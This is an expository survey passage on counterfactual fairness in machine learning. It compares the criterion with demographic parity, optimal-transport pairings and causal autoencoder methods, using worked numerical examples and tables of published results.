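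A Markov decision process describes repeated decisions. At each step a person is in some state, a decision-maker takes an action, and the person moves to a new state and produces a reward. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and, here, A. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest total reward.

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, software used patients' reports of their pain and opioid use to choose between a short automated call, a longer recorded call and a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. The researchers cite evidence that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain, so a policy that relies on the reports could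 give them less counselling.

They calculate the state each patient would have been in under every value of A and give the policy the whole set. The set is the same whichever group the patient belongs to, so a policy that uses only this set and the patient's past actions is counterfactually fair. They also prove that, if the process follows the same rules every week, the best policy of this kind needs only the current set of states. Existing learning algorithms can therefore find it.

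Let μ(s, action, a) be the average next state for someone in state s. For a patient in group a, the state she would have had in group a′ is

s′_t = s_t − μ(s_{t−1}, action, a) + μ(s′_{t−1}, action, a′).

Suppose average pain in the first week is 6 in group 0 and 5 in group 1. A patient in group 1 reports 6, one point above her group's average, so in group 0 she would have reported 7. Under the action she receives, the expected score next week is half of this week's score plus 3 in group 0, or plus 2 in group 1. Her expected score is therefore 5, but she reports 6 again, one point more. In group 0 she would have reported 3.5 + 3 + 1 = 7.5. Starting from her actual first score would give only 7, because it leaves out the difference carried over from the first week. The method therefore has to go through the weeks in order and store each patient's counterfactual states.

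The data covered 207 patients over 12 weeks. The table shows the share of decisions that would change if a patient's protected attribute were different:

| Policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A | 44% | 59% | 61% | 39% |
| Leaves out A | 10% | 10% | 8% | 21% |
| Preprocessed states | 6% | 8% | 7% | 16% |
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from leaving out A. Preprocessing reduced the share by only another one to five percentage points. The estimated total reward was between 56.5 and 57.3 for every policy, including the random one, so the study provides little evidence about how much fairness reduces reward. The researchers generated the counterfactual decisions with a model they had fitted to the same data, so the percentages are only as reliable as that model.

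Like the Level 3 model of law school grades, the method assumes that noise is additive. This assumption fails if, for example, members of one group report 20% less pain instead of a fixed number of points less.

The definition also takes past actions as given. If an earlier policy unfairly denied a patient counselling and her pain worsened, her counterfactual states are those she would have had in the other group after missing the same counselling. Wang, Shi and colleagues describe a stricter version that would correct for such decisions, but it would lower the reward the best policy can achieve.

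## Is a representation that is independent of the protected attribute counterfactually fair?

Independence alone does not make a representation counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness depends on what a person's representation would have been if they had belonged to another group, and many answers fit the same data. However, the two criteria coincide under some causal assumptions, and researchers disagree about how much those assumptions matter.

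### The criticism of the fair autoencoder

In the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues criticised the fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues. It assumes that the protected attribute A and a hidden code together produce the features X, which looks like a causal model. It then penalises differences between the groups' codes. Kusner and colleagues call this penalty "neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness".

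The penalty is unnecessary if the model correctly describes how A and the background variables U produce the features, with U independent of A. Averaging the inferred codes over everyone in a group then gives

Σ_x p(u | x, a) · p(x | a) = p(u | a) = p(u),

so the codes already have the same distribution in both groups.

The penalty is not sufficient. Suppose that X = A + U, with U standard normal. One encoder subtracts A, so its code is U. A second encoder outputs U in group 0 and −U in group 1. Both produce standard normal codes in both groups, and both let a decoder given A rebuild X exactly, so without labels they score equally on the training objective. But an applicant with A = 1 and X = 3 has U = 2, so the second encoder gives her the code −2. In group 0 she would have had X = 2 and the code 2. Training with labels would favour the first encoder if U affected the outcome in the same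 way in both groups.

Kusner and colleagues describe the penalty as giving similar codes to people with the same X in different groups. It actually compares the groups' whole distributions, but the criticism still applies, as the flipping encoder shows. Kusner and colleagues recommend justifying the model of X causally and then using the U it implies without further adjustment.

### The argument that the criteria are equivalent

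Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness adds little to the older criterion of demographic parity.

The first is that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. They assume that U is independent of A. Then

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = Σ_x P(x | a) · P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | x, a)

= Σ_x P(x | a) · P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | x, a)

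= P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a)

= P(Ŷ = y | A = a′).

The second line uses counterfactual fairness, which lets us replace a with a′ for each record. The last line uses the independence of U. Once we set A to a′, the prediction depends only on U, which has the same distribution in both groups.

We can also turn a predictor that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one. The new predictor returns the original predictor's output, U, which is independent of A because the original predictor satisfies parity. In the new model, A does not affect U, so changing A leaves the prediction the same.

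The second argument proves much less than it seems to. The bank whose two branches each approve a different group satisfies parity. If we labelled each of its decisions "U" and called it a background variable, the bank would pass the test, even though every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Silva says the error is to treat a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. In a causal model, U has to help produce X, which the relabelled decision does not do.

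Rosenblatt and Witter partly concede this. They write that their result applies when someone has only a predictor and can choose the causal model, and they cite Nilforoshan and colleagues' proof that parity is not enough for counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. But a regulator who asks whether a bank is counterfactually fair is asking about the world the applicants live in, so the bank cannot be free to choose the model.

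### Six predictors on the law school data

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six ways of predicting first-year law school grades. Three were their versions of Kusner and colleagues' three levels. The fourth was an ordinary regression, and the last two applied simple corrections to it, one by standardising each prediction within its group and the other by matching ranks across groups.

The test for parity used the Kruskal–Wallis H statistic, which compares the average ranks of the predictions in four groups defined by race and sex. With four groups, a value above about 7.8 is evidence of a difference at the usual 5% level.

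| Predictor | Error (RMSE) | H statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 0.881 | 829 |
| Level 1, as implemented | 0.933 | 221 |
| Level 2, latent knowledge | 0.936 | 0.35 |
| Level 3, residuals | 0.908 | 69 |
| Standardising within groups | 0.919 | 0.17 |
| Matching ranks | 0.921 | 0.04 |

The two corrections were more accurate than the latent knowledge model and much easier to compute. The test found no difference between groups for either correction or for the latent knowledge model. Rosenblatt and Witter write in their abstract that the two corrections beat all three counterfactual algorithms on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. The accuracy claim is wrong, because the residual model had a lower error than either correction.

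The Level 1 result provides little evidence about counterfactual fairness, because Rosenblatt and Witter used every feature except A instead of only the features that A does not affect.

The residual model's failure is more informative. If its causal model were right, the residuals would be independent of race and sex, and so would the predictions. The H statistic of 69 is therefore strong evidence that the causal model is wrong. Silva similarly argues that a predictor built on a wrong causal model was never counterfactually fair, so it can't be an example of a fair predictor that violates parity. A parity check can thus expose a wrong causal model, but passing it does not show that the model is right.

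The H statistic measures only differences between groups, so the experiment cannot show that the two corrections are counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter rely on the relabelling argument for that claim.

### Keeping people in order

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared how the six predictors ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men. The two corrections kept the order of the full regression, while the three counterfactual methods changed it drastically and disagreed with one another. They propose that a fair algorithm should preserve the original order within each group, because people will find its decisions easier to understand and trust.

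Silva replies that we should expect methods that use different information to rank people differently, especially when grades are hard to predict. He repeated the exercise with students' true first-year grades. After rank matching, the order based on the regression's predictions agreed only weakly with the order based on the true grades, so preserving the regression's order mostly preserves noise.

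The proposal also assumes that discrimination does not change how people rank within a group. Suppose two members of group 1 score 70 and 72 on a test, and discrimination has lowered the first person's score by 10 points and the second's by 2. Without discrimination, they would have scored 80 and 74, but a method that preserves the observed order still ranks the second person higher.

Rosenblatt and Witter prove with an unusual example that counterfactual fairness can conflict with preserving order. Exactly one of two people is charming, and a coin flip decides which. The algorithm predicts success for charming people if they are short and for uncharming people if they are tall. Each person has a 50% chance of a good prediction at either height, but changing height always reverses their order. Silva objects that the example depends on a link between the two people, which is outside the scope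 of counterfactual fairness. The algorithm also resembles the bank with two branches, because each prediction would flip if the person's height changed. It counts as counterfactually fair only because the records do not show who is charming.

### Silva's counterexample

Silva gives a case with one feature in which parity holds perfectly and counterfactual fairness depends on a number that no data can reveal. Let X₀ be the value a person's feature would have in group 0, and X₁ the value it would have in group 1. Suppose

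X₀ = U₀ and X₁ = 2 + U₁,

where U₀ and U₁ are standard normal with correlation ρ, and both are independent of A. The groups then have means of 0 and 2 and the same variance of 1. The obvious fair score subtracts the group mean:

Ŷ = X − 2A.

This score is standard normal in both groups, so it satisfies parity. A person in group 0 with X = 1 gets a score of 1.

To find her score in group 1, we need U₁ given that U₀ = 1. For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, we can write

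U₁ = ρ · U₀ + √(1 − ρ²) · ε,

with ε standard normal and independent of U₀. Her feature in group 1 would therefore be 2 + ρ plus noise. After subtracting the group mean of 2, her counterfactual score is normal with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above 0, as it does her:

| ρ | Her score in group 1 | Chance of approval in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly 1 | 100% |
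| 0.9 | Mean 0.9, standard deviation 0.44 | 98% |
| 0.5 | Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.87 | 72% |
| 0 | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 50% |
| −1 | Exactly −1 | 0% |

The score is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. The lender's approval rate is 50% in both groups in every row.

No dataset can tell us which row is true, because each person reveals either X₀ or X₁ and never both. Even an experiment that assigned A at random would reveal only the distribution of each. (Silva's own numerical illustration contains a slip. It sets both group means to 1 but gives the counterfactual mean of the feature as ρx, which is correct only for means of 0. It should be 1 + ρ(x − 1). His conclusion is still right.)

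The same problem affects rank matching. A person's rank within her group is independent of A, but she would not necessarily have had the same rank in the other group. Silva warns against treating such a rank as the background variable of a causal model just because it is mathematically possible.

### When people share one background variable

Many examples in this field use an equation like X = A + U. It says that the same U applies whichever group a person belongs to, which amounts to assuming ρ = 1. If the analyst also restricts herself to predictors that are linear in A and X, with no interaction between them, parity leads to counterfactual fairness. Only functions of X − A are independent of A, and X − A is U. Silva describes the result as

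"Strong Causal Assumptions ⇒ (Demographic Parity ⇒ Counterfactual Fairness)".

A shared U is not enough for counterfactual fairness without the restriction on predictors. The flipping encoder also had a shared U, and its codes satisfied parity, but individuals' codes changed when their protected attribute was changed.

Parity also implies counterfactual fairness under a weaker restriction than linearity. Suppose X rises with a shared U in both groups, and within each group the prediction never falls as X rises. A person's rank on U then determines the rank of her prediction in either group. Under parity the groups have the same distribution of predictions, so the same rank gives the same prediction. Rank matching on one continuous feature meets the condition on predictions, so whether it is counterfactually fair depends on whether people would have kept their rank in the other group.

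### Counterfactually fair without parity

Conversely, a counterfactually fair predictor need not be independent of A. A predictor that uses only variables unaffected by A is counterfactually fair, but some of those variables may be correlated with A.

In the earlier example where upbringing influenced group membership, a lender that approves everyone who grew up in the city approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. This policy is counterfactually fair because changing a person's group would not change where she grew up. Rosenblatt and Witter's proof does not apply because a background variable that determines upbringing is correlated with A.

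The lender that approved applicants by postcode had the same rates of 80% and 20%. If race affects where people live, that rule is not counterfactually fair. The two lenders' records could be identical, and their rules would differ in fairness only because the direction of causation differs.

Rosenblatt and Witter defend their assumption by saying that no causal model they know of has arrows pointing to A. Silva answers that papers introducing new ideas use simple examples, but real applications may not be so simple. He adds that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection to parity either, since they deliberately allow some effects of A.

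### Pairing people by optimal transport

If the causal model is unknown, an analyst can instead choose each person's counterpart directly. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual model as a pairing between people in one group and people in another. Each person's counterpart must be a plausible member of the other group, so the pairing has to reproduce that group's whole distribution.

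One proposed method uses optimal transport, pairing members of the two groups so that the total squared distance between pairs is as small as possible. For one continuous feature, this means matching people who have the same rank within their groups. Using body measurements of 247 men and 260 women, the method estimates that a man who weighs 80 kg and is 190 cm tall would have weighed 59 kg and been 177 cm tall as a woman.

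De Lara and colleagues proved when this agrees with a causal model. The main conditions are:

- A and the features have no common hidden cause, and no feature affects A.
- A person's group and features determine her background variables exactly.
- The features are continuous.
- The causal change from one group to the other is the gradient of a convex function, which is the form that optimal transport always takes with squared distances.

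Linear models with additive noise satisfy the last condition, because changing A shifts everyone by the same amount. In the law school data, the linear causal model and optimal transport gave fairly similar counterparts. The causal model gave some students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0, while optimal transport kept grades realistic but paired some unusual students poorly.

A small change to the causal model breaks the agreement. Suppose

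X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = A · X₁² + U₂.

A person in group 0 with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1 would have had X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 5 in group 1. Under optimal transport, if X₁ affects how far X₂ moves, then X₂ must affect how far X₁ moves to the same degree. Here X₁ affects how far X₂ moves but never moves itself, so optimal transport gives at least some people the wrong counterparts.

Any predictor that treats paired people alike satisfies demographic parity, whichever pairing is used. Parity therefore holds even under a wrong causal model, provided that the model's counterfactuals reproduce the other group's distribution. De Lara and colleagues also proved the converse, that every classifier satisfying parity is counterfactually fair under some pairing. For example, if a lender approves 40% of each group, we can pair approved people in one group with approved people in the other, and do the same for rejected people.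 Both people in every pair then receive the same decision.

Rosenblatt and Witter used nearly the same fact to argue that the criteria are equivalent. De Lara and colleagues present it as a risk, because a company could choose the pairing that makes its classifier look fair. Pairing people at random, for example, would make the same lender look unfair, because 60% of approved applicants would have a rejected counterpart. They conclude that whoever claims a classifier is fair must be able to justify the pairing.

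### When the source of bias is known

Group criteria other than demographic parity can also coincide with counterfactual fairness. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) argue that the matching criterion depends on how bias entered the data, and they describe three cases.

In the first case, the labels contain measurement errors. Suppose, for example, that race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it. The part of X that race does not affect is then independent of race. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only that part, so it satisfies demographic parity.

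In the second, the outcome affects who enters the data. Suppose 20% of both rich and poor patients have a disease. Every sick patient gets a laboratory test, as do half of healthy rich patients and a fifth of healthy poor ones. Among those tested, 33% of the rich and 56% of the poor are sick, although wealth has no effect on the disease. But among the sick, and also among the healthy, the part of X that wealth does not affect has the same distribution for rich and poor, so the matching criterion is equalized odds.

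In the third case, the features affect who enters the data. A bank may have records only of people who chose to use it, and their choice may depend on their finances and their group. People with the same finances still repay at the same rate in both groups, so a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies predictive rate parity, which Anthis and Veitch call calibration.

They tested the theory on the Adult data with an invented protected attribute. For half the records, they changed the recorded race to "other" with 80% probability, to simulate an effect of A on X, and then added each kind of bias. Their predictor averages an ordinary model's predictions for A = 0 and A = 1, weighted by group size. The table shows the remaining gap for each criterion, where zero means the predictor satisfies it.

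| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive rate parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
| Selection by outcome | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection by features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each case, only the criterion given by the theory has a gap close to zero. Demographic parity would be the wrong criterion to enforce in the second and third cases.

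The fair predictor was also at least as accurate as a model that used A directly when both were tested on data without the added bias. With measurement error, the fair predictor was right 82.0% of the time and the other model 80.3%. With selection by outcome the figures were 86.6% and 85.7%, and with selection by features both were 87.0%. Anthis and Veitch proved that under either kind of selection, the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate predictor for the unbiased population. For selection by outcome, this requires the overall share of positive outcomes to be the same in the selected and unbiased populations.

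The equivalence requires strong assumptions. The protected attribute A must have no common cause with the features or the outcome, and it must not affect the outcome, which excludes cases such as the university whose graduates face discrimination at work. Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the structure of the causal graph makes them so, not because effects happen to cancel.

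Faithfulness rules out, by assumption, representations that are independent of A only because its effects on individuals cancel out across the population. For example, suppose a second lender uses the decisions of the bank with two branches as its only feature. That feature has the same distribution in both groups, so every prediction from it satisfies parity, yet each person's feature would have been the opposite in the other group. An algorithm trained to make Z independent of A searches for representations in which the effects of A cancel, so the assumption is least safe for the methods that would benefit most from it. The experiment does not test the assumption, because it shows only that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies the matching criterion, not the converse.

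### Parity among people with the same background

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* offers a more precise connection. Let V be a background variable, such as a student's ability, that is independent of A and can be calculated exactly from her record. Her features also depend on random noise, and the counterfactual draws new noise. The paper proves that a predictor is then counterfactually fair exactly when, for every value v and every pair of groups a and a′,

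P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a′) for all y.

This is demographic parity among people with the same V, because v can be read from a student's record, and her counterfactual features are a random draw from those of students in the other group with the same v. Her counterfactual prediction therefore has the same distribution as those students' predictions.

The condition's requirements depend heavily on what counts as noise. If V explained nothing and every difference between members of a group were noise, the condition would reduce to demographic parity. If V and A determined all the features, everyone with the same V would need the same prediction. The paper avoids Silva's unknown ρ by drawing new noise for the actual prediction as well as the counterfactual one. This choice depends on what fairness should mean, which we cannot determine from data.

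Because V is independent of A, parity at every value of V implies parity overall, but parity overall does not imply parity at every value of V. In a simulation, V ran from 0 to 1, and the main feature was V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other. The highest values of the feature therefore belong to people with a high V in one group and a low V in the other, so rank matching across whole groups treats people with very different V as counterparts. The matching removed the overall gap but left 25% of the original unfairness among people with the same V.

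The paper's own method divides V into intervals, since few people share exactly the same value, and matches ranks only within each interval. This removed both gaps. The upper bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The paper also proves that no method can learn the ideal fair predictor at a faster rate.

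On the law school data, the researchers inferred V with Kusner and colleagues' latent knowledge model and compared Black and white students. Their method reduced unfairness among students with the same V to 0.9% of its original level, while rank matching across whole groups reduced it to 8.8%. Both methods had errors about 5% larger than the uncorrected model's.

The results were much worse when a variational autoencoder inferred V. A predictor that used only V still had 69% of the original overall gap between the races, which is possible only if the inferred V itself depends on race. The paper's method retained 77% of the overall gap, because it equalises predictions only among students with the same V and cannot correct for differences in V between groups.

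## How are variational autoencoders built to be counterfactually fair?

A counterfactually fair autoencoder has nearly the same parts as the fair autoencoder that uses an MMD penalty, but its designers treat the decoder as a causal model of how A and U produce a person's features. If the causal model is right, changing A and running the decoder again gives the features the same person would have had in the other group.

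### The common design

Most of these methods assume that U is independent of A, and that together they cause both the features X and the outcome Y. They work in three steps:

1. An encoder estimates U from a person's record.
2. A decoder takes this U and a different value of A, and generates the person's counterfactual features.
3. A predictor learns either from U alone, or from the ordinary features with a penalty whenever its predictions for the actual and counterfactual features differ.

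Suppose the true equation is X = 2A + U, and an applicant in group 1 has X = 5. A good encoder finds U = 3, and a good decoder gives her X = 3 in group 0. A predictor that uses only U then treats both versions of her alike. A penalised predictor minimises

(squared error in predicting Y) + λ · (Ŷ for actual features − Ŷ for counterfactual features)².

Suppose also that Y = U + A and the groups are equally large. Without a penalty, the best predictor is X − A, which changes by 1 when A changes. With the penalty, the best linear predictor changes by 1/(1 + 4λ), which is 0.2 for λ = 1 and 0.02 for λ = 10, but is not zero for any finite weight λ.

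With the penalty, the finished predictor runs without the encoder, so the encoder can use the outcome Y during training. This is a practical advantage over predicting from U, where the encoder cannot use Y.

Both kinds of predictor depend on the decoder. Suppose it has learned a shift of 1.5 between the groups instead of the true shift of 2. Under this decoder, the predictor X − 1.5A appears fair, and it gives the applicant 3.5 in group 1. In group 0 she would actually have had X = 3 and a prediction of 3, so her prediction changes by 0.5. But a test that generates her counterfactual features with the same decoder gives her X = 3.5 in group 0 and shows no change. Most published tests of these methods on real data generate counterfactuals this way.

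### The causal effect autoencoder

The design comes from research on medical treatments. In *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017) wanted to estimate a treatment's effect when a hidden factor, such as wealth, influences both who receives it and how well they do. Records may not include a patient's wealth, but they contain proxies for it, such as postcode and type of job.

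Their causal effect autoencoder assumes that a hidden variable u produces the features x, the treatment t and, together with the treatment, the outcome y. It estimates the result of giving someone the treatment as

P(y | x, do(t = 1)) = ∫ p(y | t = 1, u) · p(u | x) du.

Suppose 70% of patients with a certain record are wealthy. With a drug, 90% of wealthy patients and 60% of poor ones survive. Without it, 80% and 50% survive. The formula gives survival rates of 81% with the drug and 71% without it, so the drug adds 10 points. If 80% of the wealthy patients but only 20% of the poor ones take the drug, simply comparing patients with this record who take it with those who don't gives survival rates of 87% and 61%, a gap of 26 points.

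Louizos and colleagues proved that the formula is correct if the model has recovered the joint distribution of the hidden variable, the features, the treatment and the outcome. This condition is hard to meet because nobody observes the hidden variable. It requires sufficiently informative proxies and training that finds the right model. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theory about when an autoencoder will recover the joint distribution.

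They tested the method on 11,984 pairs of same-sex American twins who each weighed less than two kilograms at birth. The "treatment" was being the heavier twin, and the outcome was death within a year, which happened to 18.9% of the lighter twins and 16.4% of the heavier ones. They hid one twin from each pair, using a rule that depended mainly on the length of the pregnancy, and gave the models only noisy copies of that length. With little noise, all methods were about equally good at predicting whether the hidden twin died, and the autoencoder was slightly worse at estimating the average effect. With a lot of noise, the autoencoder was much more accurate than logistic regression or an ordinary neural network.

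The twins provide a real answer to check against. Fairness researchers have nothing similar, since nobody has a twin who differs only in race.

*A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) later found that the causal effect autoencoder seems reliable in some simple cases, but misestimates effects if the hidden variable is misspecified or the data have a complicated distribution. Louizos and colleagues had earlier run a small simulation with a single binary hidden variable, and giving the model five continuous ones meant only that it needed more data. The disagreement matters for fairness because nobody knows how many hidden variables lie behind a person's record, or what type they are.

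### Adding the protected attribute

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, gave A a place of its own in this model. In their version, A and U both influence the features, the treatment and the outcome:

X = f(U, A), T = g(U, A), Y = h(U, A, T), each with added noise.

Treating the sensitive attribute A as a separate cause means it can explain why past decision-makers treated the groups differently, and why the same treatment led to different outcomes across groups. If A were listed among the features, the model would treat it as another noisy clue to the hidden variable.

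The test data came from a programme that gave intensive child care and home visits to premature babies with low birth weights. A was whether the mother was white. Madras and colleagues simulated each child's treatment and outcome under both values of A, so they knew the true effects. They hid birth weight from the models. The table compares the better of their two versions with three alternatives. Regret is how far average outcomes fall short of those under the best possible treatment policy. The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups in how often the policy chooses the better treatment. Lower is better in every column.

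| Model | Error in the effect of A on Y | Same, with two informative features removed | Regret | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neural network | 3.28 | 4.30 | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| Four networks, one for each combination of A and T | 3.71 | 4.59 | 0.31 | 3.4 |
| Causal effect autoencoder, A as a feature | 3.04 | 4.19 | 0.21 | 3.3 |
| Causal effect autoencoder, A as a cause | 2.78 | 3.95 | 0.19 | 3.0 |

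Most of the improvement in the treatment policy came from using a causal effect autoencoder at all, and treating A as a cause added a little more. The simulation changes a child's treatment and outcome when the mother's race changes, but it never generates new features, which is the step that matters most for counterfactual fairness. This may be why the version that ignored A when inferring U and rebuilding X did better.

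Madras and colleagues mention counterfactual fairness only as a future use. A hospital could assess every patient as if they all belonged to the same group and choose treatments based on the predicted outcomes.

### Risk scores for hospital patients

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) used the design to predict from electronic health records whether a patient would die in hospital and whether their stay would be unusually long.

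They doubted that ordinary counterfactual fairness suits medicine. If a patient's sex affects her chance of dying, the criterion forbids a score that reflects this, even a perfectly accurate one. But a score that is too low can leave a disease untreated, and one that is too high can lead to unnecessary treatment with costs and side effects. They therefore require equal predictions only when the outcome would have been the same:

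P( Ŷ_{A←a} | x, a, Y_{A←a} = y ) = P( Ŷ_{A←a′} | x, a, Y_{A←a′} = y ).

Like equalized odds, individual equalized counterfactual odds allows a perfect predictor, but it compares two versions of one patient instead of two groups.

The training loss has three parts. In this formula x′ and y′ are the features and outcome that the autoencoder generates for the patient in another group a′, and h is the predicted risk:

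L = error(h(x, a), y) + λ₁ · error(h(x′, a′), y′) + λ₂ · [y = y′] · ( logit h(x′, a′) − logit h(x, a) )².

The bracket [y = y′] is 1 if the two outcomes agree and 0 otherwise. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and using it makes the penalty stricter for low risks. The penalty is 0.29 for a change from 20% to 30%, but 6.3 for a change from 1% to 11%. This is reasonable when predicting deaths in hospital, where the second change would turn a very safe patient into a worrying one.

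The method let Pfohl and colleagues trade predictive performance for fairness, but they measured fairness with counterfactual patients from the same kind of autoencoder that supplied the training examples. They call the study a proof of concept and give no guarantee that the autoencoder recovers the true causal effects. Their criterion also relies more heavily on generated data than ordinary counterfactual fairness does. If the decoder incorrectly predicts whether a woman would have died had she been a man, the second term trains the predictor on a false outcome, and the third applies the penalty to the wrong patients.

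### An adversary for the hidden variables

All these methods need a U that contains no information about A. If U does contain some, the decoder can infer a person's group from U instead of using the new value of A. The "counterfactual" features are then much like the actual ones, and a predictor can pass a test of counterfactual fairness without being fair.

Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, report that an ordinary autoencoder leaks too much. Pfohl and colleagues had responded with an MMD penalty that pulls each group's codes towards the same prior. This requires enough people with each value of A, so it does not work for a continuous attribute such as age. Grari and colleagues replaced the penalty with an adversary that predicts A from U. Their encoder and decoder minimise

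(error in rebuilding X and Y) + λ₁ · MMD(all codes, prior) + λ₂ · (adversary's success at predicting A),

while the adversary tries to increase its success. The remaining MMD term compares the whole population's codes with the prior, so it needs no groups. For a continuous A, the adversary predicts a mean and a variance.

They measured the leak by the largest correlation that any function of U can have with any function of A, which is zero only if U and A are independent. The table gives this correlation for encoders that use X and Y but not A. The last column is for an invented car insurance dataset.

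| Constraint on U | Adult | COMPAS | Bank | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| MMD between each group and the prior | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| MMD between groups | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Adversary | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The adversary removed much more information about the sensitive attribute than MMD did on the three real datasets, but it never made the representation independent of that attribute. A neural network estimated these correlations and, like any probe, may have missed some of the information that remained.

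Grari and colleagues trained predictors with a penalty on the difference between actual and counterfactual predictions. They measured unfairness as the average squared difference between the logits of the two predictions. On real data, the counterfactuals for this test came from their own adversarial autoencoder. This favours their method, because only its predictor had been trained on counterfactuals from that autoencoder.

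The simulated insurance data allow a better test because the researchers wrote the equations that generate them and could therefore calculate every driver's true counterfactual features. In these equations, the driver's age and five hidden traits, such as aggressiveness and inattention, determine four features and the cost of claims.

| Predictor | Adult: accuracy | Adult: unfairness | Simulated: accuracy | Unfairness, generated counterfactuals | Unfairness, true counterfactuals |
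|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.2% | 0.0114 | 99.5% | 0.1426 | 0.1838 |
| Penalty, unconstrained U | 83.3% | 0.0008 | 95.9% | 0.0757 | 0.1327 |
| Penalty, MMD | 83.8% | 0.0024 | 99.3% | 0.0893 | 0.1557 |
| Penalty, adversary | 83.7% | 0.0002 | 93.2% | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |

With the true counterfactuals, the adversarial method is still about a hundred times fairer than the others, which is good evidence that it works when its causal graph is right. However, it lowers accuracy by six points. The MMD version does little better than having no penalty.

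The results were weaker when age and cost were continuous. The best version of the method cut unfairness by more than 99% (from 0.249 to 0.0013) when measured with counterfactuals the model generated, but by 82% (from 1.12 to 0.20) when measured with the true ones. Measuring with the model's own counterfactuals therefore missed most of the remaining unfairness, even though the data followed the assumed graph exactly.

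A continuous attribute also has infinitely many counterfactual values, so training has to sample them. Grari and colleagues use a second adversary to choose the values where a person's prediction changes most. For a 75-year-old driver, it mostly chose much younger ages rather than ages near 75, where predictions barely differed. On data about crime in American communities, this method reduced measured unfairness from 0.015 to 0.008 compared with sampling evenly, and made predictions slightly more accurate.

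Zuo and colleagues group this method with *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022), among studies that weaken the link between the background variables and A. They say these studies pursue a different kind of fairness from Kusner and colleagues'. This judgement seems too strict for the adversarial method, which removes A from U to generate counterfactuals and then penalises changes in each person's prediction. But the encoder that flips the code in one group shows that making U independent of A would not be enough on its own.

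### Separate hidden variables for separate features

Changing someone's sex should not change her age. Kim and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed an autoencoder with two sets of hidden variables, which Zuo and colleagues describe and use in their experiments. The features fall into those that A does not affect, X₁, and those that it may affect, X₂:

X₁ = f₁(U₁), X₂ = f₂(U₂, A), Y = f₃(U₁, U₂, A).

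In the Adult data, where A is sex, X₁ contains age, race and native country. X₂ contains education, occupation, marital status, type of employer, family relationship and working hours. One encoder infers U₁ from X₁ and Y, and another infers U₂ from X₂, A and Y.

To push U₁ and U₂ towards independence, training uses an adversary of the same kind as in the FFVAE, one that learns to tell real pairs of codes from mismatched ones.

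The equations are hard to believe for these data. If U₁ and U₂ are independent, and neither depends on sex, age cannot be associated with marital status, but young adults are much less likely than older adults to be married. Either U₂ must contain some information about age, or the model must describe the data badly.

Kim and colleagues trained their predictor by augmentation, adding each person's generated counterfactual record to the training data. This procedure doesn't require the predictions for a person's real and counterfactual records to be equal. The counterfactual record includes a generated outcome, so if the decoder gives men higher incomes than otherwise identical women, the predictor learns to do the same.

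### Building the causal graph into the network

If researchers know more of the causal graph, they can use it to decide which parts of the network can exchange information. *VACA* (Sanchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera, 2021) gives every variable its own hidden code and connects the codes with a graph neural network. Each layer of that network passes information along one arrow of the causal graph.

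Suppose A affects salary and savings, and salary also affects savings. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues derive two rules for such a network:

- The encoder has no hidden layers. The code for savings can then depend only on savings and their direct causes, as the background variable for savings does in a causal model.
- The decoder has at least one hidden layer fewer than the number of arrows on the longest path. Here the longest path has two arrows, so the decoder needs at least one hidden layer. Information about A can then reach savings both directly and through salary. If a user fixes the salary, the second route closes and the first stays open.

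To generate a counterfactual, a user encodes the person's record, swaps the code for A with the code for its new value, and runs the decoder. The method requires the true graph and assumes that no hidden factor affects two variables. If researchers suspect that some features share a hidden cause, or do not know how those features affect each other, they can merge them into a single node with a shared code.

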